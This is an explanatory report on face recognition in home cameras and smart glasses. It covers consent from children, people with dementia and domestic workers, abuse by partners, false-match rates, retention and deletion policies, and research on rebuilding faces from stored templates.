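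Parental authority also shrinks as the child grows. A girl whose face was added to the library at six may object at sixteen to a record of when she comes home at night. The profile may still recognize her by then, since Google has said it will update its face libraries automatically. A parent who takes consent seriously would have to ask her again and be prepared to delete the profile.

For someone with dementia, the ability to decide can vary from day to day and from one decision to another. Suppose a daughter has legal authority to decide for her father and enrols him on a hall camera to alert her if he leaves the house at night. The usual standard is to choose what he would have wanted or, if that can't be determined, what is good for him, and this use could meet it. An alert that mainly saves the family from visiting might not. He can also still object by repeatedly covering the lens,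 and that ought to be given some weight even if he can't explain why he does it.

He might also own the device. A doorbell that tells him who is outside could help him more than almost anyone else, but then his visitors haven't consented. Most of them would probably agree if asked, which is a reason to ask them.

Domestic workers are adults who can understand the choice but often aren't free to refuse. For *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron*, He, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 nannies, carers, cleaners and other domestic workers in the UK. All of them regularly encountered AI-equipped devices, such as cameras and smart speakers, at work and in their own homes. At work, the employer chose the devices and the settings. Placement agencies worsened this with vague contracts, little training and dispute handling that favoured employers, and the researchers class the agencies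 as adversaries in their own right. They also describe "orphaned" profiles of workers that may persist after the job ends.

Eighteen interviews can't show how common this is, and the participants used smart devices themselves. But other research has found similar problems. *Regulation, Power, and the Compliance Paradox* (2026), a study of smart homes in Jordan, found that employers controlled the devices, while domestic workers, especially migrant women, had limited legal protection and depended economically on their employers. In *Who Cares?*, Frik, Zhan and colleagues review research in which workers kept quiet about cameras partly because they feared that complaining would make them seem dishonest. However, He and colleagues cite an earlier study in which migrant domestic workers in the UK worried more about government surveillance and online harassment than about monitoring by their employers.

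One participant in *Broadening Privacy and Surveillance* (2024), who hires domestic workers, liked the idea of a camera on a small child's carer but said "there needs to be agreement". A former babysitter in the same study wondered whether babysitters could use the recordings to check for abuse by the parents. A carer's agreement would mean more if she were told about the camera before accepting the job, while she could still take another. Telling her early wouldn't help much, though, if every family using her agency had a camera.

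### What people say they want

The most detailed recent figures concern smart glasses and come from *Mind the Gap* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 525 people in China. The researchers asked 293 of them to imagine being near someone wearing camera glasses. They asked the other 232, recruited mostly from enthusiast groups and brand forums, to imagine wearing a pair. Both groups considered six settings: a street, a shopping mall, a meeting room, a hospital, a private party and a gym.

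Bystanders were more worried than wearers overall, scoring 5.07 against 4.59 on a seven-point scale. The difference was largest, at 0.79 points, at the private party among friends, where people are assumed to be relaxed about cameras. Bystanders also wanted control over the sharing of recordings and consent beforehand significantly more than wearers were willing to offer them. The consent gap was widest in the gym among strangers, at 0.81 points.

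Depending on the scene, between 65% and 90% of bystanders said they would take defensive action. The most common response was to avoid the camera (52% to 80%). Between 26% and 51% would ask the wearer to stop recording, and no more than 13% in any scene would complain formally. The scenes were imaginary, and people are probably bolder in a questionnaire than they would be in real life.

A small light on the glasses comes on during recording to notify bystanders. Only 41.3% of bystanders and 35.3% of wearers considered it sufficient. When asked what would motivate people to protect others' privacy, 76.8% of bystanders named moral responsibility and 42.7% named legal requirements.

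These numbers may not hold for the wider public, because the bystanders came from university mailing lists and more than 80% of participants had a degree. The survey was also about recording in general, and recognition was only one of the things a wearer might disclose, so it doesn't measure how many people would refuse to have their faces enrolled.

In 2025, Frik and colleagues surveyed 761 people in the US about smart home devices. Each participant imagined being either the owner of a smart camera, speaker or door lock, or a bystander in the owner's home (a domestic worker, housemate, overnight guest or Airbnb customer). They rated how acceptable it would be to share the bystander's data with various recipients for various purposes. The recipient and the purpose affected the ratings most. Sharing video or audio was less acceptable than sharing a log of how the person had used the device.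 Whether the owner had been open about the device made no significant difference, which suggests that a notice may not be enough to make sharing acceptable. This fits Nissenbaum's view that where information goes matters more than the procedure.

Frik and colleagues also found no significant difference between people playing owners and people playing bystanders, which seems to contradict *Mind the Gap*. The most likely explanation is that the studies formed their groups differently. Frik and colleagues assigned the roles at random, so similar people filled both. The wearers in *Mind the Gap* were largely gadget enthusiasts, and those more familiar with the glasses were even less concerned. If so, the gap may depend less on whether people are owners or visitors than on whether they like these devices. But the studies also differed in country and device, and one asked about recording while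 the other asked about sharing.

Survey findings about friends and family conflict. *Investigating Bystander Privacy in Chinese Smart Home Apps* (2026) reports that, in earlier research, people close to a device's owner tended to worry less about their data than people who barely knew the owner. Frik and colleagues describe a study by Chiang and colleagues in which participants set the strictest consent requirements for devices owned by the people they lived with, stricter than for a rental host's devices. People may trust a housemate more and still expect to be asked, since they would be on camera every day and the housemate could easily ask.

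## How can a face library at home harm the people in it?

Adding Chris to a face library without asking may wrong him even if it does him no further harm. Whether it does depends mostly on who owns the camera. The library gives the owner a record, searchable by name, of who came to the house, when and with whom. The software can also misidentify people, which causes a different kind of harm.

Ordinary home cameras already record most of these visits, but finding one person in weeks of video takes a lot of work, as a California case shows. According to Law&Crime's *Woman spying on ex-husband livestreamed over 700 hours from inside his home*, a woman pleaded guilty to misdemeanour eavesdropping after spying on her ex-husband through his Ring cameras. In his request for a restraining order, he said she had watched for about 44,640 minutes over two months, an average of 12 hours a day. The cameras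 covered the inside and outside of the house, including the children's rooms.

Face recognition was not central to the case. But on a Ring account with Familiar Faces, someone who only wanted to know how often a particular friend came round could now filter the recordings by the friend's name instead of watching for 12 hours a day.

A log of named visits also shows patterns that nobody would notice on a single evening. The owner could work out that Chris comes mostly on Tuesdays, that he stopped coming in March, and that her flatmate's sister tends to arrive ten minutes after him. In most households nobody would care about these patterns, but they matter when one person in the house wants to control another.

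### A partner who watches the door

The evidence is strongest for abuse by partners and former partners, though nearly all of it concerns cameras in general. Refuge, a British domestic abuse charity, warns that people can misuse video doorbells to monitor who comes and goes. *The rise and risks of tech abuse*, a page by the London law firm Mishcon de Reya, reports that Refuge has named Ring doorbells and Amazon's Alexa devices as two of the products abusive partners use most.

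*It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail* (Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 17 people who support victims of partner abuse in the US and with three victims. They described 39 instances of abuse through connected devices, including indoor and outdoor cameras, hidden GPS trackers and thermostats. Victims struggled to prove the abuse because the devices rarely show signs of misuse. Those who still lived with the abuser found it nearly impossible to stop the abuse.

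The researchers looked for people who had experienced this kind of abuse, so their count can't be used to estimate how common it is. *You, Me, and IoT* (2020), a survey of 508 people, gives a rough idea of how common household monitoring is. Fifteen percent of respondents said they had used internet-connected products to monitor others in their household, and 9% said someone had monitored them. These figures probably include many parents checking on their children.

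WomensLaw, a legal information site for abuse victims, explains that an abuser can isolate someone by watching who comes to the door and harassing visitors remotely until they stop coming. A face library would make this easier. Suppose a husband installs the doorbell and holds the account. His wife's sister visits while he is at work, the camera adds her as a New Face, and he types in her name. After that, he gets a phone alert whenever she arrives, wherever he is. He can order her away through the doorbell's speaker, or ask his wife that evening why her sister has come three times this week. His wife can't delete the entry because the account is his.

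This sequence is a prediction. It uses only features that Ring already sells, but the documented cases above involve live video, recordings and trackers.

Monitoring may also continue after someone moves out. Vice reported an older case in which a man admitted using an iPhone app to listen to conversations in a woman's home through its smart-home system. She had an engineer change the password, but the system logged more remote connections afterwards. A spokesperson for the manufacturer thought the engineer had probably changed only the security system's password and not the one for the administrator account above it.

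The same feature could protect someone in danger. A woman who fears a violent ex-husband could add his face to the library and see his name on her phone before she opened the door. Few people would think she needed his consent. This works only if she controls the account and the software recognises him.

### A stalker with smart glasses

*A Systematic Review on Crimes facilitated by Consumer Internet of Things Devices* (2025) lists stalking and spying among the offences people can commit with smart home devices, including cameras and doorbells. Stalking with face recognition in Meta's glasses is still a prediction, because the feature, NameTag, never reached customers.

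A stalker already recognises the woman he is following, so face recognition would help him more by identifying the people around her. If he saw her with a friend once and named the friend in the app, smart glasses could pick that friend out later in a crowd, and following the friend might lead him to the woman's new address. The glasses would also log sightings wherever he walked, not just at the doorstep.

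If Meta's app had compared new faces with the "pending" folder in its code as well as with named contacts, a man who saw the same stranger on the train on Monday and Thursday could have learned her routine without knowing her name. The reporting doesn't establish that the app would have made that comparison.

### Nannies, cleaners and carers

According to *Privacy threats in intimate relationships* (2020), employers watch household workers to check the quality of their work, to guard against theft, and to keep the children or elderly people in their care safe. The paper also points out that relatives commit most elder abuse. A family that installs a camera to protect a grandmother from her carer may therefore be giving the footage to the people more likely to mistreat her.

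The interviews by He and colleagues with domestic workers include one account of violence. A live-in nanny from the Philippines, who described a previous job with cameras even in her bedroom, said that an employer saw on camera that a colleague was using her phone, demanded to check it, and slapped the colleague. When the employer asked for the nanny's phone, she handed it over at once. The violence was the main harm, but it followed from what the employer saw on the camera.

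Most of the other accounts are milder. One worker said, "You start to act for the camera, not for yourself." Some live-in workers feared that employers would use alerts from cameras that detect a baby's crying to judge how quickly they responded. Several migrant workers feared that turning down a job with intrusive cameras would put their visas at risk or get them blacklisted by an agency.

A face library would also give an employer a record of her cleaner's hours. If she had enrolled the cleaner's face, she could look up when the cleaner appeared at the door on every working day that year, and a kitchen camera could add sightings through the day. This is an inference from what the products do. The interviews describe cameras and voice assistants, not disputes over a log of recognised faces.

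Some of the workers liked having cameras around because they saw recordings as proof of good work and as protection if a child or an employer remembered events differently. A log of arrivals could also support a cleaner whose employer had underpaid her. But the employer owns the log and can delete it or decline to look at it.

### Couriers at door after door

When Ring launched its face recognition feature, Senator Markey predicted that couriers would bear the greatest privacy risk. *Just in Time for Holiday Deliveries* (2025), from his office, warned that Ring might scan and store drivers' faces every time they dropped off a package. SmarterArticles describes three proposed class actions against Amazon and Google that make similar allegations on behalf of delivery workers, neighbours and others.

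These complaints are about the scanning itself. Further harm is harder to show because each owner sees only what her own cameras recorded and can't follow a driver from street to street.

Households use footage against couriers, sometimes fairly. One domestic worker interviewed by He and colleagues used footage from a camera in their own home to prove to a delivery company that a driver had left a cardboard parcel out in heavy rain. With a face library, an owner could also gather footage of every earlier visit by the same driver and attach it to the complaint. A customer who had quarrelled with a driver might label his face "rude one", and the label would appear at his next delivery without his ever seeing it. It is unclear how many owners would do either.

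### How often would the name be wrong?

The software can also give a stranger somebody else's name. The chance of this depends on *N*, the number of people in the library, and *f*, the false match rate, which is the chance that a single comparison wrongly matches two different people.

The chance that a single comparison correctly comes out as "not the same person" is 1 − f. For the stranger to remain a stranger, all N comparisons must come out that way, and if they are independent the chance of this is (1 − f) multiplied by itself N times. The chance that he gets at least one wrong name is whatever is left:

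P = 1 − (1 − f)^N

A full Ring library holds 50 people, and a camera on a busy doorstep might see strangers 40 times a day. If the false match rate f is 0.0001 per comparison, the chance P that the camera gives a stranger a wrong name is about 0.5% per sighting. That makes 0.2 wrong names a day, or one every five days. If f is 0.001, P is about 4.9%, and the owner gets about two wrong names a day.

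| False match rate per comparison | 10 people in the library | 50 people in the library |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00003 | One wrong name every 83 days | One every 17 days |
| 0.0001 | One every 25 days | One every 5 days |
| 0.001 | One every 2.5 days | Two a day |

These inputs are illustrative, and Amazon doesn't publish Ring's real error rate. The table mainly shows that a tiny-sounding error rate can still cause regular mistakes, and that mistakes increase roughly in proportion to the number of people enrolled.

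The formula also assumes that f is the same for every comparison and that an error in one comparison doesn't make an error in the next more likely. Household libraries tend to violate both assumptions because they contain many relatives. If an owner has enrolled three sisters and their cousin comes to the door, the cousin is more likely than a random stranger to match any one of them, and if she resembles one sister, she probably resembles the others. Her chance of getting a wrong name is therefore higher than one calculated from a general value of f.

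Poor images also link the comparisons. If the light behind a visitor leaves his face dark, the software compares the same bad template with all 50 profiles, so the template's flaws affect every comparison. Because the errors cluster, fewer sightings get a wrong name than the formula gives for the same average f, but the software repeatedly misidentifies the same people. It might label one courier "Chris" every evening and never mislabel another.

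The formula doesn't fit every product. NIST's *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard* (2025) says that some software doesn't make N separate comparisons, and that its error rate may barely grow with the size of the library. NIST is the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency that runs the best-known tests of face recognition.

### What the official tests found

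NIST tests software submitted by its makers, using large collections of official photographs. The best programs rarely miss someone who is in the database. ID Tech's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024) gives a miss rate of 0.15% for software from the Japanese company NEC. Results have improved since then. IDEMIA Public Security (2026), a French supplier, announced in August that it ranked first in most of NIST's latest one-to-many tests, including a search among 12 million people. In the test that searches for border photographs, it made over 40% fewer errors than its 2025 entry.

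False matches can be extremely rare too. In its analysis by demographic group, NIST set each program's threshold so that 0.2% of searches for East European women who weren't in the database produced a false alarm. It calculates that this corresponds to about 6 false matches per 100 million comparisons. At that rate, a doorbell that compared 40 strangers a day with a library of 50 people would give a wrong name about once in 22 years.

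There are two reasons not to expect that at a front door. The photographs were much better than a doorbell's because staff took them with the subject facing the camera in good light. A company selling convenience may also choose a looser matching threshold so the software misses fewer friends.

The low rate also doesn't apply to everyone. With some programs, NIST found a false alarm rate about 200 times higher for East Asian women than for East European women, and about 19 times higher for West African women. With the better programs in the same table, no group's rate was more than three times that of East European women. Part of the gap comes from the test database, which held over three times as many East Asian women as East European women, so there were more people to confuse them with. After NIST adjusted for the numbers enrolled, West African women still had a false match rate about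 4 times that of European women in one case and about 60 times in another. In the second case, their rate was also 125 times that of European men, so European women had a higher rate than European men.

Age also affects how often false matches occur. NIST tested one program from the company Innovatrics by comparing pairs of portraits at a single threshold. The program confused two Polish men aged 20 to 35 about once in 16,000 comparisons. The rate was about one in 200 for Kenyan women aged 20 or under and one in 72 for Nigerian women over 65. If an elderly Nigerian woman enrolled five friends of her own age and background, then by the formula another woman like them who came to the door would get a wrong name about 7% of the time. For five young Polish men and a sixth at the door, the figure would be about 0.03%. No doorbell is known to use that program, but people often have friends of their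 own age and background, and false matches are most common between such people.

Better cameras alone wouldn't close these gaps. According to NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, false matches occur mainly because faces are physically similar, and they occur even in pristine images. A group that is scarce in the training photographs can have a higher false match rate. Poor photographs may make these gaps larger or smaller, depending on the program.

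Bad images raise the number of misses. NIST groups people by country of birth, not skin tone, but it notes that underexposed pictures of dark-skinned people lead to more misses, as does a camera set at the wrong height for someone very tall. A doorbell on a dim porch could easily have both problems. It might keep labeling a black son-in-law "New Face" while identifying his white wife by name.

When Markey asked Amazon about bias, Ring replied that it tests accuracy across gender, ethnicity, age and appearance, and checks before release that its models meet its requirements for every group. It also said it does "not publicly disclose detailed test results". NIST's figures for the gap between groups range from threefold to 200-fold, so outsiders cannot tell whether Ring's checks were demanding without seeing the results.

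### A wrong name at the front door

Suppose the software mistakes a courier for the owner's friend Chris. Usually she glances at her phone, sees a man with a parcel and thinks no more about it. The mistake matters more if she acts on the name without looking, because she might unlock the door for him from her office.

She may also have turned off alerts for Chris because he comes so often. If the software then mistook a burglar for Chris, she would get no alert when the burglar reached the door.

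The error can harm Chris because the log would place him at the house on a night when he was somewhere else. That could be dangerous for his friend if her partner is jealous and checks the log.

The worst outcome would follow if the software mistook a harmless visitor for someone the household fears. AM 920 The Answer's *Wife of man who shot lost DoorDash driver* shows how badly a frightened or angry householder can misjudge a visitor. Footage showed the householder coming out with a handgun and firing into his lawn, then apparently shooting at the car as the lost driver turned round to leave. No face recognition system had misidentified the driver, but an alert naming a violent ex-husband could make that kind of mistake more likely.

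In most cases, the owner can look at the video and correct the name. She knows what Chris looks like, the picture is on her phone, and the correction takes seconds. Staff at Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, were much worse placed because they were checking strangers against pictures of other strangers. According to the Federal Trade Commission, the chain's face recognition system produced thousands of false matches. The commission banned Rite Aid from using the technology for five years.

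The reply is weaker for a courier or a neighbour's cleaner, whose face the owner may barely know, and it does not address alerts that never arrive. It also depends on the owner wanting the record to be right, and a controlling partner may prefer to believe the log. In the DoorDash case, the householder's wife admitted deleting doorbell video of the shooting.

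## How long are faces kept, and can a non-user have them deleted?

An entry in a face library can do less harm if it is deleted soon. How soon depends on the product, whether the owner has named the face and, with Ring, whether anyone else has come to the door.

### Ring's changing answers

Ring has described its rule in several different ways. In autumn 2025, EFF asked Amazon what happens to the face data of someone the owner never names. Amazon answered that the system removes it if the person doesn't reappear within the owner's video storage period, which it gave as 30 to 180 days. Under that rule, an owner who kept video for six months would also have kept strangers' face templates for that long.

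On 21 November, Ring told Senator Markey that it deletes unnamed faces after 30 days and stores a named face "until a customer chooses to delete it". In its launch post of 9 December, Ring again gave 30 days for unnamed faces, but also promised to remove "unused profiles" after 30 days. Taken literally, that would delete the profile of a relative who visits only at Christmas.

By spring 2026 Ring had added a limit for named people too. According to its current American help page, Ring deletes the whole library of profiles if the owner's cameras recognise nobody at all for 180 days. Ring's *Familiar Faces (beta)*, a help page for British customers, says all profiles are deleted "after 180 days of no recognition". This could also mean that each profile has its own six-month limit, as Neowin's *Ring faces fresh lawsuit over facial scanning 'Familiar Faces' feature* reported.

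Ring's six-month deletion clock restarts for everyone each time the camera recognises the doorbell's owner coming home. If Chris falls out with her and never visits again, his profile therefore lasts until she deletes it, turns the feature off or stops paying for it. If he had his own clock, his profile would be gone in six months. Markey's complaint that owners may keep face scans indefinitely is still true of almost any occupied house.

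The 30-day limit for unnamed people starts at the last sighting, so a meter reader who comes four times a year gets a new profile each time and is on file for about 120 days a year.

### What the other makers do

| Product | Named profile | Unnamed profile | If the owner turns the feature off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Stays until the owner deletes it or the cameras recognise nobody for 180 days | Goes 30 days after the last sighting | The library goes 180 days after the last recognition |
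| Blink | Goes after 180 days "of no recognition" | Goes 30 days after the last sighting | Named profiles go after 180 days, unnamed ones after 30 |
| Google Nest | Stays until the household deletes it | Google gives no period | The library may disappear |
| Google Photos | Stays while Face Groups is on and the account is active | Same as for named people | Google deletes all face models, groups and labels |

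Blink's wording for named profiles is as ambiguous as Ring's used to be. The Nest entries draw on two sources. Nest's retention statement lists the face library among the data Nest keeps until the owner removes it. Google's *Troubleshoot familiar face detection* tells owners whose library has disappeared to check whether their subscription has expired or recognition is off on every camera.

Turning off face recognition on a Ring or Blink camera doesn't immediately delete the face templates. Blink presents this as a convenience, since the owner can turn the feature back on without enrolling anyone again. An owner who cancels her Blink plan can view and delete profiles for 30 days, but Blink keeps named profiles for 180 days. Read literally, this policy lets Blink keep a visitor's template for five months after the owner loses the ability to delete it.

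Deletion is simpler in Google Photos, because switching off Face Groups deletes everything the feature made. Google also deletes the face data of accounts that are inactive for more than two years. But its policy lists no way to delete one person's face models and keep the photos. If Chris asks a friend to delete only his face models, she would have to delete every photo and video he appears in or turn off face grouping for everybody.

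### What a visitor has to do

In its letter to Markey, Ring says customers can delete their own personal information through their account settings or customer support. It advises everyone else only to contact the device owner, and that advice covers recordings, not face templates.

So Chris first has to find out that face recognition is on, which he can't tell from the doorstep. Eight Virginia residents who sued Google over Nest cameras in June 2026 describe the same difficulty, complaining that they "cannot identify which devices scanned them or on which occasions with certainty", as quoted by SmarterArticles.

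The non-user then has to reach the right member of the household. On Ring that is the account owner, so asking someone else in the home won't be enough. On Nest, any adult in the home can open the library.

A Ring camera's owner might refuse to delete a visitor's face profile. Ring's British help page tells owners that visitors can withdraw their consent at any time, and that the owner must then remove the profile "without delay". The American page doesn't mention withdrawal. Neither page describes any way for a visitor to complain to Ring if the owner doesn't remove the profile.

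If she agrees, he has to take her word for it, because Ring doesn't notify him. Even an honest owner can miss a profile, since the software sometimes splits one person into several. She might delete "Chris" and overlook a second profile of him in sunglasses among the New Faces. On Nest, Google says that deleting a face applies only to the home the owner has selected, so if she also has cameras at a holiday cottage, she has to delete him there separately.

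Chris can at least message his friend, but a courier can't realistically track down every household that has her template. If she delivers to 2,000 different addresses in a year and one in thirty has recognition switched on, about 67 households would have her template at some point. To find them, she would have to ask at all 2,000, which would take about four working weeks at five minutes a door.

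A deletion request would achieve very little for a visitor whom the owner has not named. If she never returns, her profile on Ring expires within a month anyway, and if she does return, the camera enrols her again. Deletion requests matter most to people whom the owner has named and who have stopped coming, such as a former cleaner or an ex-partner. These people are often the ones who least want to contact the owner.

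### Why Amazon can't just look him up

Writing to Amazon would be simpler for Chris, but to find his template, the company needs to know which account holds it or what his face looks like. The template is a list of numbers in somebody else's account, perhaps stored with a first name that many other owners have typed too.

If a non-user who wants his face deleted knows which house it was recorded at, he could send Amazon the address and a photograph, and Amazon could compare his face with at most 50 profiles. He would also be telling Amazon that he visits that address. If he doesn't know the house, Amazon would have to compare his photograph with every library it stores.

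A million households with full libraries would have 50 million profiles. If Amazon compared a non-user's photograph with all of them, it would wrongly match about three other people's profiles at the strict setting in NIST's tests, which allows 6 false matches per 100 million comparisons. At a rate of one in 10,000, it would wrongly match about 5,000. Amazon would then have to delete strangers' profiles along with his or ask him for more proof of who he is.

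The request would have required more data than it removed. Amazon had some numbers and perhaps the name "Chris", but afterwards it could have his full name, photograph, contact details and a list of the houses he visits. Amazon could discard all of this after the search, but he would have to trust it to do so.

A search by photograph could also be abused. A man looking for his ex-wife could send in her picture, pretend to be her and learn which front doors she uses. The company could guard against this by deleting the matches without revealing where they were, but then an honest applicant couldn't tell whether it had deleted anything.

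The companies respond that keeping each library separate protects people. Ring wrote in its launch post that face data "stays private to your account", and Amazon told EFF that it uses "database isolation". When EFF asked whether Ring would be technically able to identify every camera that had detected a particular person if the police compelled it to, Amazon answered "No."

This is a good argument against the search by photograph. Anyone who fears a national face database shouldn't want Amazon to build one to process deletion requests. But it doesn't justify storing strangers' templates in the first place, and Amazon wouldn't have to search for templates it had never stored. Amazon could also change how Ring separates the libraries, since they are all on its servers and its software has to read them to recognise anyone.

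Apple has a stronger version of this argument. It can't read the face data in its home camera system, so it can't run such a search or remove Chris from his friend's library.

### What deletion leaves behind

If the owner deletes Chris on Ring, his profile, the face recognition data and the images used for recognition are removed, but he stays in her videos. Blink states that deleting a profile doesn't remove the person from videos, and it replaces his name on past events with "Person". Software could compute a new template from any clear recording of his face that remains.

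Ring owners can store video for 1 to 180 days, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review*. Recordings may stay on Ring's systems for up to 72 hours after the owner deletes them, although its chief executive, Jamie Siminoff, has claimed that deletion happens in "real time". Ring also keeps clips that owners post to Neighbors, its app for sharing footage locally, and owners can't recall video they have given to the police.

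A recording can remain on a company's servers after it disappears from the app. In January 2026 someone abducted Nancy Guthrie from her home in Tucson, Arizona. She had a Nest doorbell without a paid plan, and the camera was disconnected during the abduction, but investigators still recovered footage from what they called "residual data located in backend systems". Android Authority explains that the three-hour limit on event previews without a subscription applies only to what the user can see, and that Google has separate rules for its own servers. The recovered footage was video, not face templates, and few people would object to this use of it.

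Google says that deleting data from its systems generally takes about two months, including up to a month in which it can restore the data, and that encrypted backups can last six months. Face models that a Google Photos user deletes could therefore remain in a backup for up to six months. Google aims to stop using deleted data at once, so this is mainly a risk if somebody breaks into the backup or a court orders Google to hand it over.

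Deletion schedules don't cover copies that other people hold. Amazon says shared users on a Ring account also see the names in their notifications, so one of them could keep a screenshot of "Chris at Front Door" for years. Google warns that deleting an item doesn't remove the copies held by people the user shared it with. If one of those people has Face Groups turned on, their account makes its own face models from the picture.

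A face could also leave a trace in a trained model. Each training picture slightly changes the network's internal numbers, and nobody can later isolate and delete one person's share. This is why regulators have sometimes ordered companies, including Ring, to delete algorithms as well as data. Amazon told EFF that it doesn't use Familiar Faces data for training, but in its letter to Markey it made an exception for "limited data sets" whose participants had expressly consented, for example in beta trials. Markey had asked whether everyone subjected to face recognition could opt out of training. The participants in a camera trial are presumably the camera's owners, and the letter doesn't address the visitors in their recordings.

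### Facebook's billion templates

In November 2021, Facebook began the largest deletion of face templates that any company has announced. Pesenti (2021), then Meta's vice president of artificial intelligence, wrote in *An Update On Our Use of Face Recognition* that Facebook would shut down its face recognition system and delete more than a billion people's templates. More than a third of Facebook's daily users had opted in to the system.

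Facebook avoided the identification problem because it deleted every template. Each template also belonged to the account of the person it represented, whereas a doorbell's face library is kept in someone else's account. Zellmer and other non-users had no stored templates to delete, though the shutdown should have stopped the software from scanning their faces in friends' photographs.

The decision made Facebook's automatic photo descriptions less useful to blind users. The descriptions had named people in about 4% of photos, but afterwards could only give the number of people. Pesenti acknowledged that this was a difficult tradeoff and said the reasons for accepting it were growing public concern and unclear rules.

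Meta deleted the templates but kept the photographs and the names that users had typed on them, which it would need to make new templates. Facebook went on encouraging people to tag their friends by hand. Meta also kept working on the technology. Pesenti thought recognition on a person's own device was promising for future products and wrote that Meta would "continue to be public about intended use". A little over four years later, the app for Meta's glasses contained core parts of NameTag, and Meta hadn't announced them.

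## Can a face be rebuilt or traced from a stored template?

*LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and colleagues, 2026) rebuilds faces from features extracted from face images. The usual reassurance about face libraries is that they hold only strings of numbers, which nobody can turn back into faces. The Ninth Circuit relied on evidence to that effect about Facebook's templates in Zellmer's case. China's 2025 rules on face recognition rest on a similar idea, and generally forbid organisations to store raw face images and direct them to use extracted features instead, according to *LBFTI*.

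Researchers in the field now accept that an attacker can recover an approximate face from an unprotected template, a process called *template inversion*. *Is it Possible to Generate Irreversible PolyProtected Templates from Face Embeddings* (2026) treats this as established, and also that an attacker can extract traits such as sex, age and hair colour. Researchers still disagree about how good the rebuilt face is and what a thief could do with it.

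### Why the numbers are enough

A template loses information. ArcFace, a recognition network that many researchers use, reduces a picture to 512 numbers, while a colour picture only 128 pixels square contains 49,152. Many pictures of Chris therefore produce almost the same template, and nobody can work out from it which one the camera took. But the network has learned to keep whatever separates him from other people, and much of the remaining information therefore describes his appearance.

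An attacker doesn't need the original picture anyway. An image generator that has learned from thousands of other people's photographs what faces look like can supply the skin, hair and background, while the template steers it towards one person. The attacker wants a picture x for which

S(F(x), t) ≥ τ

where t is the stolen template, F(x) is the template that the recognition network computes from the new picture, S is the cosine similarity and τ is the match threshold.

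Checking this takes some access to the network as well as the template. At best, the attacker has a copy of the network, but in a harder case they can only submit pictures and see the templates or scores that come back. Wang and colleagues assume the attacker has a copy for their main results. When they relied on queries alone against one of the networks, 40% of people became recognisable after 20,000 queries.

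Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *Inverting Black-Box Face Recognition Systems via Zero-Order Optimization in Eigenface Space*, rebuilt faces without a template. Their attack assumes a service that scores how closely a submitted picture resembles an enrolled person, and it used about 40,000 queries per face. A home camera's app shows its owner a name but no score, so the attack doesn't directly apply to it.

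### Three recent experiments

In a 2025 study, Wang and colleagues tested an attack called DiffMI on 1,000 news photographs of 100 people and 1,000 celebrity portraits. They attacked four networks, including two designed to resist inversion. They checked whether each network matched the rebuilt face to *other* photographs of the same person, which is harder than matching it to the photograph that the template came from.

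Han, Li and Denzler (*Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, February 2026) tested whether reconstructed faces would fool recognition systems other than the one under attack. They used 1,000 celebrity portraits, then 500 small news photographs, and set each checking network to accept one stranger in a hundred. Shen and colleagues, whose paper appeared in April, used a stricter setting of one in a thousand. Like Wang and colleagues, they compared the reconstructed faces with other photographs of the same person.

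| Study | Templates from | Photographs | Accepted by the attacked network | Accepted by other networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | ArcFace | News | 99.6% | 91–96% |
| Wang and colleagues | FaceNet, an older network | News | 98.6% | 60–73% |
| Han and colleagues | IRSE50 | Celebrity portraits | Not tested | 66–99% |
| Han and colleagues | IRSE50 | Small news pictures | Not tested | 45–88% |
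| Shen and colleagues | ArcFace | News | 95% | 60–94% |
| Shen and colleagues | ArcFace | Same people at different ages | 33% | 8–26% |

Wang and colleagues report success rates of 84% to 93% for the two networks designed to resist inversion, but these averages include the network under attack. Without it, they fall to about 80% and 91%. Both are still higher than the 66% for FaceNet, which was not designed to resist inversion. The researchers suggest that a network may be "intrinsically vulnerable" because it is very good at telling people apart.

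A partial leak can also be enough to rebuild a face. When Han and colleagues discarded more than 70% of the numbers in each template, ArcFace still accepted about a third of the rebuilt faces.

### Seeing, impersonating and finding

A thief who rebuilds Chris's face first learns roughly what he looks like. Wang and colleagues showed ten people faces rebuilt from one of the resistant networks, and in 71.5% of cases they judged the rebuilt face and the real one to be the same person. When they had to pick the real person from three candidates who looked somewhat alike, they were right about 80% of the time. In a test by Shen and colleagues, 156 people choosing among four faces were right 92% of the time, but the wrong options were random faces, which made the test easier.

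A thief may be able to search stolen templates by appearance without rebuilding the faces. In *Unmasking Face Embeddings*, Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026) converted templates into a form that a general image-and-text model could use. They could then search the templates with phrases such as "a person wearing eyeglasses", almost as accurately as if they were searching the original pictures. The method could also name well-known people, because the general model was trained on online data that included them, but it probably couldn't name private people.

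A thief often wouldn't need to rebuild faces from a home face library, though. Ring stores the images used for recognition with each profile, so a thief who copied a whole library would presumably have real pictures of Chris. Rebuilding matters more if only the templates leak, or if a company deletes the photographs and then guards the templates less carefully because it thinks they are harmless.

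Passing as Chris is harder than the table makes it look. The researchers fed the rebuilt pictures straight into the software, whereas a thief with a locked phone has to show one to its camera, and the phone may check that a live person is there. Some phones do this badly. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (Prabhakar, Xu and Saxena, 2025) cites reports from 2023 and 2026 that a printed photograph could fool a large fraction of the smartphones on sale. But a thief could just as easily print a photograph from Chris's social media, so a stolen template helps most against people who have kept their faces off the internet.

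The third danger is that someone could use the template to find Chris in other databases. The experiments support this much better for small databases than for large ones. At Shen and colleagues' setting of one false acceptance in a thousand, a search through a million people would return about 1,000 strangers and perhaps Chris, while a search of another household's library of 50 people would have only about a 5% chance of any false match. The strict setting in NIST's tests was roughly 17,000 times tighter, and none of the three experiments used anything close to it.

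The attacker may also be able to skip the picture. One company's network can't directly use another's templates, but Rubab, Tong and Ross (2026), in *Compatibility of Face Embeddings Across Deep Neural Networks*, found that a simple translation fixes this. Two networks arrange faces in much the same pattern, rather like two maps of one town drawn with north in different directions. Given templates of the same faces from both, the researchers looked for the matrix W that makes the total of

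‖aW − c‖²

as small as possible, where a is a face's template from the first network and c is its template from the second. They tested W on people it had not been fitted to. Before translation, comparing ArcFace templates with those of another network, AdaFace, found 0.8% of true matches in news photographs, with false matches held to 1%. After translation it found 97%. On a set of celebrity photographs the best result was 68%.

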